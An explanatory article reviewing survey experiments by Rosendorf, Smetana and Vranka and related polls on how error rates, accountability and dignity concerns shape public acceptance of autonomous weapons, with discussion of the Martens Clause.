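# Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka on how firmly the public opposes autonomous weapons

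## Why public opinion matters to the case for a ban

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (*Security Studies*, online 25 September 2023, first issue of 2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined what makes Americans more or less willing to accept autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets. In their survey of 999 US adults, only 7% of those who read nothing about error rates preferred an autonomous drone to one controlled by a human pilot. The share was much higher among people who read that the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians.

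Since 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has pressed governments to ban autonomous weapons by treaty, and it cites opinion polls among its main arguments. Polls show more opponents than supporters. But a ban would have to last for decades while the technology changed, so it matters whether people object to something permanent about these weapons or to faults that engineers might fix.

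### Autonomous weapons and remote-controlled drones

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots" and diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapon systems". A remote-controlled drone is different because a distant human pilot decides which target to hit, even if software handles navigation, landing or refuelling. In principle, the same aircraft could be either, depending on whether a person or software chooses the target.

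Rosendorf and colleagues give the Israeli Harpy as an existing example of an autonomous weapon. After launch it searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto the source, and the people who launched it cannot call it off once it has found a matching target. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Campaign, however, wrote in *Heed the Call* (2018) that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. It defined them by the absence of "meaningful human control", which leaves more room to argue about whether a particular machine qualifies.

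### From opinion polls to a treaty

Polls matter to the legal case for a ban because of the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, great and small powers had deadlocked over how much authority an occupying army should have over local people. Martens proposed a general sentence to cover whatever the new treaty left out. Under the modern version, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), international law still protects civilians and fighters in cases no treaty covers, through custom, principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

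Human Rights Watch builds much of its case on those last words. Existing treaties contain general rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, but none deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the clause applies to them. Human Rights Watch looks for evidence of the public conscience in opinion polls, the statements of experts and religious leaders, and the positions governments take. It finds opposition to autonomous weapons in all three and concludes that states should ban them in advance. As a precedent, it cites the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers that states adopted in 1995, after critics had described such lasers as abhorrent to the conscience of humanity.

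Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force. *Ethics as a Source of Law*, an essay by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2017) for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out three readings. The narrow reading, which powerful states tend to prefer, is that the clause merely confirms that customary law still binds states on matters that treaties don't cover. On the moderate reading, the clause can guide the interpretation of existing treaties but doesn't prohibit anything by itself. Only the broad reading makes public conscience an independent source of law, and the claim that the clause could already make autonomous weapons illegal depends on that reading. The United States has rejected that reading. In the UN talks on these weapons, American diplomats said that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though they accepted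 public conscience as a relevant frame for discussing the ethics.

A new treaty does not need the broad reading, because states may ban a weapon for any reason they find good. Polls then serve as political evidence, so it matters how good that evidence is. Human Rights Watch concedes that polls alone are not a sufficient measure of the public conscience, since the wording of a question influences the answers and the answers need not reflect moral thought. Sparrow adds that the relevant public is the whole world, and that few respondents know much about these weapons, which in 2017 were still mostly hypothetical. He also notes that opinion can shift quickly, which would leave the law uncertain at any given moment. He would reserve the term "public conscience" for conclusions that a wide range of people reach by giving each other reasons, rather than use it for a tally of opinions.

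### The early polls

In May 2013 the polling firm YouGov put two questions from the political scientist Charli Carpenter to 1,000 Americans; the wording and results are in Carpenter (2013), *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*. Respondents first read that a human controller pilots a drone remotely, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions on their own. They then said how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war. Carpenter varied the noun between "robotic weapons" and "lethal robots" to see whether the campaigners' language affected the answers. Of the respondents, 39% strongly opposed the trend and 16% moderately opposed it, which together give the 55% that later writers cite. Another 26% favoured the trend and 18% were not sure. On the second question, 53% supported a campaign for a global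 treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life, and 19% opposed it.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers, and reported in a 2013 post on the blog Duck of Minerva that many of the "not sure" group leaned towards caution. One wrote that the idea sounded like "too much room for error". In a 2014 article for Good Authority, a political science site, she said that supporters wrote mostly about protecting American troops, while opponents wrote about conscience, human judgement and harm to foreign civilians. Hardly any of these Americans suggested unprompted in 2013 that autonomous weapons might spare civilians, although some experts were already making that argument. The possibility of sparing civilians was the consideration that later moved Rosendorf's respondents most.

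The market research company Ipsos asked the question in other countries for the Campaign. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. They then said how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) covers 18,795 adults, and its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) covers 20,505.

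| | Published 2019, 26 countries | Published 2021, 28 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 61% | 61% |
| In favour | 22% | 21% |
| Unsure or no opinion | 17% | 17% |
| *Opponents' reasons:* | | |
| Machines should not be allowed to kill | 66% | 66% |
| The weapons would be unaccountable | 54% | 53% |
| They would be subject to technical failures | 45% | 42% |
| They would be illegal | 21% | 24% |

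Human Rights Watch (2021) put the later figure for opposition at 62% rather than 61%, a trivial difference. In the 2019 publication, opposition by country ranged from 78% in Turkey to 37% in India, where half the respondents were in favour. Americans were less opposed than most, with 52% against and 24% in favour. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), opponents still led by 48% to 39%. The Ipsos samples over-represent richer and better-connected people in India, China, Brazil and several other countries, so the 61% does not measure world opinion.

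Campaigners used poll results to press for negotiations. An Ipsos poll in January 2017 found that 56% opposed autonomous weapons, and when the figure reached 61% in a later poll, a spokeswoman for Human Rights Watch said that public sentiment was "hardening". Some of that rise may be real, but the earlier poll covered only 23 of the 26 countries, and Ipsos slightly revised the question between the two polls. Over the next two years, overall opposition stayed at 61%.

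The reasons in the table are harder to interpret than the totals. Opponents could choose several reasons from a list, so the 66% who agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill include many who also worried about accountability or malfunctions. Only an experiment can show which objection a person would drop if the facts changed, and whether dropping it would change their view of the weapon.

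### Horowitz's experiment and Carpenter's objections

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published such an experiment in *Research & Politics* in 2016. One group answered a question similar to Carpenter's with no context, and 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other groups first read scenarios about protecting US troops and military effectiveness. Some respondents read that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others read that they were not. Opposition fell when the weapons appeared more useful or offered troops protection. Horowitz concluded that "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual" and that it was too early to say, based on that opposition, that the weapons violated the Martens Clause.

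Rosendorf and colleagues write that opposition weakened "substantially", whereas Carpenter, replying on Duck of Minerva, called the primed respondents "somewhat less averse". She also reported that 50% remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. The baseline was 48%, so her figure is hard to reconcile with a fall in opposition and is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Horowitz used a convenience sample, which does not mirror the population, but his baseline broadly agreed with Carpenter's finding that opponents outnumbered supporters.

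Carpenter accepted that the prompts had changed people's answers but denied that the change had anything to do with public conscience. She argued that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had led people in only one direction, since nobody in his study read about robots running amok or killing civilians indiscriminately. Her deeper complaint was about the meaning of "conscience", since a person who accepts a weapon because it protects their own side's soldiers has weighed that interest against a moral objection they may still hold. She compared surveys on torture, in which some Americans accepted it when the question assumed that it would work, but a majority still opposed it.

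Jason Millar and AJung Moon (2016), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, make a related point about survey questions that name a technology's use. They imagine a survey asking whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Respondents can answer from their views on terrorism without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. But Millar and Moon also warn that a question about autonomous weapons that names no use may simply make people think of the Terminator films.

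Horowitz replied to that second difficulty by arguing that nearly every question frames its answer, including the plain ones. He wrote that asking people how they feel about autonomous weapons mixes their view of autonomy with their view of weapons, so that someone who opposes all weapons looks like an opponent of autonomy. He added that most people know little about the subject and, in a real political debate, would hear from governments and campaigners before making up their minds. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were against them, and he wanted to know whether that opposition would survive favourable information. If it had, the case for a settled public conscience would have been much stronger. In a longer version, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz added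 that the Martens Clause does not exclude weighing costs and benefits from moral judgement. Carpenter answered in the comments that she did not object to survey experiments as such, but to asking people, as she saw it, to set their consciences aside before answering.

Each of them had identified a real weakness in the other's evidence. Protecting one's own troops is a poor test of conscience, and a context-free poll cannot separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of war. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's design largely avoids both problems. Their respondents chose between two armed drones, either of which would keep the troops out of danger, and the information about error concerned harm to civilians. Carpenter herself had classed protecting civilians as a moral argument rather than a pragmatic one. Her complaint about one-sided prompts still partly applies, since none of the groups read that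 the autonomous drone was the more dangerous one.

### Three hypotheses about the opposition

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm even when the algorithm does better. Rosendorf and colleagues cite research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and take it as evidence that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. In medicine, consumers preferred a doctor's advice because they believed a computer could not account for their individual circumstances.

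The term needs some care when applied to weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka wrote in 2023 that no technology could yet tell lawful from unlawful targets as well as human judgement can. Someone who rejects an autonomous drone because they expect it to kill more civilians is making a forecast, which may be sound. They show aversion in the strict sense only if they still reject the drone after learning that it makes fewer mistakes.

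The authors therefore distinguish contingent concerns, which better technology could remove, from non-contingent concerns, which no technical progress removes. A high error rate is a contingent concern, while the view that machines must never decide to kill is non-contingent. Worries about responsibility can be of either kind. A rule naming the liable officer may satisfy a person who asks only that somebody be liable when civilians die. Another person may think it unjust to punish an officer for a decision that the officer could neither control nor foresee, and that objection remains however accurate the weapon becomes.

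From this the authors derived three hypotheses:

1. Support for autonomous weapons will increase as their misidentification risk, the stated chance that a strike wrongly takes civilians for fighters, falls relative to that of human-operated systems.
2. Support will increase when people know that there are accountable military officers in the chain of command.
3. People who are more concerned about violations of human dignity will be less likely to support autonomous weapons.

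Researchers can vary what respondents read about error and accountability, so the first two hypotheses can be tested experimentally. Respondents' concern for dignity already exists before the survey, so Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka could only measure it and look for a correlation with people's choice of drone. The reasons that opponents gave Ipsos suggest that the moral objection would matter most and technical failure least.

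## How stated error rates changed people's choice

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran their main experiment from 7 to 9 June 2022 on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Prolific's participants tend to be younger, more liberal, better educated and more often male than the average American, so the researchers set quotas for gender and party. Even so, *Algorithmic Aversion* reports that 63% of the 999 respondents held a university degree, against 48% in Census Bureau figures, and that a third were political independents, against 44% in a Gallup poll.

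### The scenario and its five versions

Respondents first answered questions about themselves, including how they felt about robots, and then read a story in three parts. The United States had joined a UN-mandated force to end an insurgency by Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group in Nigeria. The force had received intelligence about a suspected insurgent training camp in a nearby village, and its commander was deciding whether to attack with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The third part explained how the two drones differed. Everyone also read that a strike from afar would keep the UN troops safe but might kill or injure civilians whom the drone or its pilot mistook for targets.

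The five randomly assigned versions differed only in what came next. The control group read nothing more. The other groups read "data from previous operations" giving the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents with each drone. The remote-controlled drone's risk was the same as the autonomous drone's in the equal-risk version, modestly higher in the unequal-risk version, and much higher in the highly unequal version. The fifth version repeated the equal-risk text and added that military officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths, so it tests the effect of responsibility rather than error rates.

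The authors kept the stated risks low because they worried that a strike with a high chance of killing civilians would look indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They drew partly on data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian.

Respondents then said which drone they wanted the commander to use. They could answer "neither", but those who did then had to pick one of the two. The main results use this final two-way choice, a measure the authors borrowed from surveys about the use of nuclear weapons. The authors also ran a separate analysis that kept "neither" as a middle answer. Finally, respondents explained their choice in their own words and answered a check question about the percentage they had read. The main analysis includes those who answered it incorrectly.

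### A modest advantage moved most people

Few people chose the autonomous drone when the text gave it no advantage, but most chose it when they read it was even modestly less likely to hit civilians.

| What respondents read about risk | Group size | Chose the autonomous drone | Odds ratio against the row above | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 216 | 16 (7%) | | |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 28 (14%) | 2.011 | 0.034 |
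| Modestly lower for the autonomous drone | 188 | 117 (62%) | 10.24 | below 0.001 |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 204 | 137 (67%) | 1.241 | 0.308 |

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report the 7%, the odds ratios and the p-values. The other shares are calculated from the only whole numbers of people that, given the size of each group, reproduce the published results.

An odds ratio divides the odds of an answer in one group by the odds in another. In the control group, 16 people chose the autonomous drone and 200 did not, so the odds were 0.08. In the equal-risk group, 28 did and 174 did not, so the odds were 0.16 and the ratio between the groups is about 2. The ratio in the next row is 10.24, although the share of people choosing the autonomous drone rose only about four and a half times, from 14% to 62%. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if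 the text had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant.

The jump from 14% to 62% is by far the most reliable result. It is much too large to be due to chance, and it held up under other statistical methods.

The doubling from 7% to 14% is much less robust. If two of the 28 people in the equal-risk group who chose the autonomous drone had chosen the other one, the p-value would have risen above 0.05. The effect is also no longer significant when the researchers leave out people who failed the check question, or when they weight the answers to make the sample resemble the US population. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that people become more willing to choose autonomous weapons when told they are no riskier than human pilots. Even in the equal-risk group, about 86% chose the human pilot.

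With a much larger advantage, the figure rose only from 62% to 67%, which is not a statistically significant difference. With groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 or 5 percentage points to a rise of about 14. Still, most of the shift had already occurred at the modest advantage, which suggests that respondents cared more about which drone was safer than about how much safer it was.

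About a third of the last group chose the remote-controlled drone even though they had read that it was much more likely to hit civilians. These people come closest to algorithm aversion in the strict sense, though some may not have believed the figures. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) describes a comparable pattern for other weapons, in an American experiment that randomly varied the type of weapon in a military strike, its effectiveness and the expected civilian casualties. Casualties had the strongest influence on support, but respondents also preferred some types of weapon to others, and these preferences persisted when the other features of the strike changed.

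### What people assume about the two drones

The control group saw no error rates, so its members had to rely on their own beliefs about how often each drone would make mistakes. To measure such beliefs, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave the control text to a separate sample of 300 Americans and asked them to estimate each drone's risk of misidentification. The average estimate was around 55% for the autonomous drone and around 37% for the remote-controlled one.

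The respondents then chose a drone. Those who thought the autonomous drone less risky than the remote-controlled one were more likely to choose it. Those who thought the risks roughly equal still tended to choose the remote-controlled drone, as the equal-risk group did in the main experiment.

*Algorithmic Aversion* describes this analysis slightly inconsistently. It says the authors subtracted the estimate for the remote-controlled drone from the estimate for the autonomous drone, so a higher number would mean that a person considered the autonomous drone more dangerous. If so, the reported odds ratio, which is above 1 (1.036), would mean that people preferred the drone they thought more likely to hit civilians. The authors conclude the opposite, and they are almost certainly right. Their test comparing the two average guesses has a negative sign, as it would if they had subtracted the autonomous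 drone's higher figure from the remote-controlled drone's lower one. They most likely did the same subtraction here and described it the wrong way round.

Read that way, each percentage point in the autonomous drone's favour multiplies the odds of choosing it by 1.036. In a rough calculation linking the two studies, closing the 18-point gap between the average guesses would multiply the odds by about 1.9, close to the odds ratio of 2.0 between the equal-risk and control groups. The match may be partly luck, since the samples differed and the 2.0 is uncertain. But it fits the idea that some people in the control group rejected the autonomous drone because they assumed it would make more mistakes.

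The same calculation greatly underestimates the next step. To multiply the odds by another 10.24, the autonomous drone would need an advantage of about 66 percentage points, but the scenario gave it only a modest one. A small advantage that people read as fact therefore affected their choices far more than a similar difference in their own guesses. This may be because people know their guesses are uncertain, whereas the scenario presented its figures as the record of past operations. The figures may also have given respondents an obvious basis for choosing between two otherwise similar options.

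The guesses also complicate the comparison between the control group and the equal-risk group. People in the survey imagined risks for both drones roughly three to four times the one-in-eight figure that had guided the authors' choice of percentages. Those who read the equal-risk text therefore probably learned both that the drones were equally accurate and that both were more accurate than they had supposed. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two pieces of information. This matters less for the comparison between the equal-risk and unequal-risk groups, because both had read specific, low figures.

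Most control-group respondents who chose the remote-controlled drone mentioned the danger of mistakes in their written reasons. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." Others expected a trained person to be better at telling civilians from insurgents, or thought an autonomous drone was more likely to do something unexpected.

A further survey of 1,037 Americans asked people to compare the drones on several points, including accuracy, cost and military effectiveness. Among 162 people who had read the control text and made these comparisons before choosing a drone, those who expected the autonomous drone to misidentify fewer people were more likely to choose it. So were those who thought it more likely to accomplish the mission, and those who thought killing by a computer program more ethical.

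The main experiment shows that information about error can change people's choice, but it does not prove that fear of error causes their initial aversion. A person who already dislikes autonomous weapons may guess a high error rate because of that dislike, or give error as a reason because it is easy to put into words. Asking people to estimate risks before they choose may also push them to make the two answers agree. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka say that the main experiment alone does not establish error as the sole or primary cause.

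The low expectations also had some basis. The authors mention incidents in which the Patriot, a highly automated American air defence system, mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. They also explain why future autonomous weapons might do better than soldiers. Machines do not have to protect themselves when they are unsure of a target, they can process information from many sensors quickly, and they do not feel the fear or anger that can cloud a soldier's judgement. In the unequal-risk versions, people had to imagine that autonomous weapons already did better.

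### Choosing a drone is not the same as approving of it

The 62% and 67% measure respondents' choice between two ways of attacking the camp, not their support for autonomous weapons. Those who wanted neither drone still had to pick one. Someone who opposed the whole operation could sensibly choose the drone that would kill fewer civilians without thinking that armies should own autonomous weapons.

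The 7% figure does not mean that 93% of the control group opposed autonomous weapons, since a person could find both drones acceptable and still slightly prefer the piloted one. A two-way choice records a slight preference and a firm conviction as the same answer, so it can also exaggerate how far attitudes have moved. If many people had only a weak preference for a human pilot, a small difference in civilian risk would be enough to change their choice, and the result would look like a large reversal in attitudes.

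Horowitz's earlier experiment, which asked about support for the weapons themselves, found a smaller shift of 20 points, compared with 48 points between Rosendorf's equal-risk and unequal-risk groups. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, support was 41% when respondents read about offensive weapons that were no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better. The difference in what the two experiments asked probably explains some of the gap, but they also gave people different kinds of information, so it may not explain all of it.

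An earlier survey question may also have led some people to choose the human pilot. Before choosing, respondents said how much they approved of drone strikes abroad, and the authors acknowledge that this could have made the remote-controlled drone seem the more respectable answer. They think a large effect is unlikely, because the question did not specify a type of drone and because people tend to answer more candidly online than to an interviewer. Every group answered the same question, so any effect would change the 7% more than the differences between groups.

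The experiment measures those differences well. They support the authors' first hypothesis, about misidentification risk, but are much weaker evidence of how many Americans would approve of using an autonomous weapon.

### The same question in four countries

The original experiment was also limited because all its respondents were American and the enemy was a terrorist group, Boko Haram. People may accept methods against terrorists that they would reject against another state's soldiers. If so, the scenario would have made autonomous weapons look more acceptable than they are.

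*Mind over Metal*, a follow-up published in *International Studies Quarterly* in February 2026, addressed both points. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, now including Anja Dahlmann as a fourth author, surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Besides the information about risk, they varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

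*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, where Smetana and Vranka work, reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets, and that the enemy's identity had no significant effect. It also reports that Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall than those in the other three countries.

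The result for the enemy's identity makes it less likely that the original finding depended on a terrorist target. The similar response across countries matters more for the international debate, because it suggests that sensitivity to civilian risk is not unique to Americans. Initial support for the weapons still seems to differ between countries, since it was higher in China.

Other surveys also suggest that baseline preferences differ. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also covers, 71% of respondents preferred that their own country fight with remotely operated rather than autonomous weapons, compared with the 93% who chose the piloted drone in the American control group. The same review includes a 2024 Japanese study by Arai and Matsumoto, whose participants put protecting civilians ahead of protecting soldiers but had no significant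 preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. These surveys used different questions and samples, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide to national differences, but they make it unwise to treat the 7% as a measure of how people in general regard autonomous weapons.

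## Why responsibility and dignity moved opinion less

Even a very accurate autonomous weapon would sometimes kill civilians by mistake, and critics object that nobody could fairly answer for those deaths. They also object that killing by machine, with no person choosing the targets, violates human dignity, even when the targets are enemy fighters. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that assuring Americans about responsibility did not noticeably change which drone they chose, and that concern for dignity was only weakly related to their choice. But they tested these objections less directly than they tested error, so these results are less certain.

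### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow gave the responsibility objection its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its software identified the soldiers correctly and perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

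As Kneer and Christen (2024) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Sparrow's argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Neither the programmer nor the commander controlled the decision to bomb, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow thinks blaming the aircraft makes no sense either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer. This leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for its deaths, and concludes that armies must not use such weapons.

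Critics reply that the commander remains answerable. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and argues that they can be morally responsible because they are in command. *Algorithmic Aversion* cites similar replies. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues that programmers and commanders would be accountable for atrocities if they disregarded the laws of war when writing the software or launching the weapon. Marcus Schulzke points out that human soldiers also act autonomously, and that armies deal with this by holding people higher up accountable for failing to prevent harm. Other philosophers doubt that a war becomes unjust merely because nobody can answer for a particular death.

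These replies are most convincing when someone has been careless, for instance by launching the weapon where civilians were likely to be. They are less convincing when an officer took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still did something nobody could have foreseen. Punishing that officer seems unfair, but so does telling the victims' families that nobody is to blame.

### An assurance that changed little

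Rosendorf and colleagues tested the responsibility objection with the fifth version of their scenario, which added accountable officers to the equal-risk text. About 16% of participants who read this version (31 of 189) chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% (28 of 202) of those who read the equal-risk text alone. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.219, p = 0.484).

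The assurance may still have had a small effect, even though the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 10. That range rules out a shift like the 48 points the authors found when the autonomous drone was modestly safer. The authors repeated the comparison in their survey of 1,037 people and again found no significant difference, which makes a sizeable effect less likely.

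In that survey, respondents who had read the passage about accountable officers did not differ significantly from the others in how hard they thought it would be to hold somebody accountable. The passage apparently failed to change the belief it was meant to change, so the experiment cannot show what people would choose if they were convinced that somebody would answer for the autonomous drone's mistakes. The passage also could not have satisfied people who share Sparrow's view that blaming an officer would be unjust.

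In the same survey, 57% found it harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. But these people were no less likely to choose that drone. The odds ratios were 0.991 for legal accountability (p = 0.919) and 0.979 for moral responsibility (p = 0.806). Judging by the p-values, each extra point on the five-point scale would change the odds by at most about a fifth in either direction. This is better evidence than the experiment provided that responsibility had little effect on the choice, because it does not depend on whether the passage persuaded anyone.

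Respondents also rarely thought of responsibility by themselves. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned it when they explained their choice, while most of those who preferred the human pilot mentioned mistakes. By contrast, just over half the opponents in the Ipsos polls selected it from a list of reasons. Many people evidently recognise the objection when somebody puts it to them, but do not think of it when choosing a weapon. The scenario may have contributed to this by ending before the strike, since people usually ask who is to blame after something has gone wrong.

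### The dignity objection

The dignity objection concerns how the decision to kill is made, even when the target is lawful. A soldier can see a human being and decide not to fire, but a machine doesn't understand what taking a life means, and the person it targets cannot appeal to its humanity. On this view, a weapon that kills by algorithm treats people as objects or data points. Better sensors would not answer this objection, which makes it the most clearly non-contingent of the three the authors tested.

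Critics find the concept of dignity vague and doubt that it matters to victims whether a person or a machine kills them. They add that human soldiers often lack the compassion that defenders of the dignity argument attribute to them, and that fewer mistaken deaths would outweigh any indignity. Someone who thinks machines must never decide to kill would reject this last point, because they do not think indignity can be weighed against lives saved, however many there are.

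A month after the experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed 836 of the 999 participants again to measure their concern for dignity. They used three questions, each answered on a six-point scale. Two asked how far people agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". For the third, respondents read that their government was considering an autonomous machine for executing prisoners, and said whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. The researchers averaged the three answers into a single score.

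People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, even after the researchers controlled for age, politics, attitudes to robots and approval of drone strikes. But the association was no longer statistically significant once they weighted the sample to resemble the US population. They suggest this may be because younger people were slightly less likely to return for the second survey. Whatever the cause, the finding is weak evidence about Americans in general.

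The association also depended on what people had read about risk. Among those who had read that the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians, the dignity score no longer significantly predicted their choice. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that many people will set aside concerns about dignity when the autonomous drone is even modestly safer. That is plausible, but this analysis had only about 170 people per group, so it could have missed a weaker association.

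All of this evidence is correlational. A general distrust of machines could lead people both to score highly and to choose the human pilot, and the study's question about attitudes to robots may not fully measure that distrust. People who had already chosen a drone in the earlier survey may also have given answers that fitted their choice, although the month between the surveys makes this less likely.

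### Does the score measure dignity?

Some of the three questions fit the philosophers' argument better than others. A person can believe that terrorists deserve dignity and still see no difference between death by autonomous drone and death by remote-controlled drone. The statement that only humans should kill humans comes too close to asking whether people reject autonomous weapons. If that item produced most of the association, the result would show little more than that people who oppose killing by machines also oppose autonomous weapons. The execution question fits best, since it asks about a machine deciding to take a life and mentions dignity, but a prisoner awaiting execution is in a very different position from an armed insurgent. The average doesn't show which item matters. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka acknowledge that their measure may miss parts of the argument and suggest adding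 comparable situations.

The 1,037-person survey asked about dignity more directly, and 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones. Yet 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to. These respondents were more likely to prefer the remote-controlled drone, but those who thought the autonomous drone more undignified were not. Other evidence also suggests that the word "dignity" does not describe what troubles people. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum found in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) that civilians rated the actions of autonomous weapons and human-operated drones equally on human dignity.

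The 71% may include people who think both drones violate dignity and people who think neither does. The first view has some support among campaigners. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, reports that in 2024 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that remote platforms could "dehumanize" their targets and reduce them "to data points". If distance dehumanizes targets, the same objection applies to a drone flown by a human pilot watching a screen.

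Some respondents in the main experiment objected on principle to machines killing, but not in the terms philosophers use. Nobody used the word "dignity" or wrote about treating people as objects. One wrote that if a drone kills people, "it needs to be done by human hands", and another that "humans have compassion, computers don't". A third thought the autonomous drone more likely to kill innocent people because a human could make "the moral choice not to fire". That answer is hard to classify as contingent or non-contingent because it is partly a moral objection and partly a prediction about error.

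Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) measured moral opposition more directly in *Beyond Killer Robots*. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether their use is morally unacceptable. Opposition on these questions was almost unrelated to support for military AI across six uses, with a standardised coefficient of −0.02. For a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, the coefficient was −0.17, meaning that people one standard deviation more opposed in principle were 0.17 standard deviations less supportive.

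These questions overlap heavily with the attitude they predict, so it is surprising that the link is not stronger. One reason may be that the survey described the system as defensive. Jungherr and colleagues expect a stronger association for an offensive weapon. Even so, their results suggest that principled opposition matters specifically for autonomous killing, and that asking about dignity is a poor way to detect it.

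### Comparing eight possible reasons

Rosendorf and colleagues analysed eight beliefs together in the 1,037-person survey and found that those about misidentification, military effectiveness and ethicality predicted people's choice. They found no significant association for the other five, which concerned cost, legal accountability, moral responsibility, dignity, and how restrained leaders would feel about using force in future. The result for military effectiveness is consistent with Horowitz's earlier finding that usefulness reduces opposition.

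Among people who expected the same accuracy, those who thought killing by computer program less ethical were still more likely to prefer the human pilot. Some of the moral objection therefore appears to go beyond fear of error, even if few people express it in terms of dignity.

The other five beliefs did not predict preference, but this is much weaker evidence. The analysis covered only about 160 people, all of whom had read the control text. If they chose the autonomous drone as rarely as the control group in the main experiment did, only about a dozen of them picked it, which is very few for separating the effects of eight overlapping beliefs. The null result for accountability is better supported, because the authors also tested it separately and found odds ratios close to 1.

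### Blame when weapons become more autonomous

Other experiments ask people to judge a strike after it has killed civilians, when blame is harder to ignore. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave Americans scenarios in which weapons with different degrees of autonomy killed civilians. The more autonomous the weapon, the less people approved of the strike and the less ethical they considered it. But the degree of autonomy did not change how much they blamed the commanders and operators.

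This is one possible explanation for the null result in the later experiment. If people already expect to blame the humans involved, they learn nothing new from a passage stating that officers are accountable. This does not fully explain why 57% thought legal accountability was harder to assign, though a person can be sure that a commander deserves blame and still doubt that a court would convict.

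Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found a different result for operators. In three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, they varied how much control a human or a machine had and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed, but their interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, declined.

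The result for reliability does not fit well with the survey in which Rosendorf's respondents expected the autonomous drone to misidentify people much more often than the remote-controlled one. Those respondents estimated the risk for each drone side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. The decline in interpersonal trust fits Rosendorf's findings better, since several respondents said they wanted a human involved because humans have compassion.

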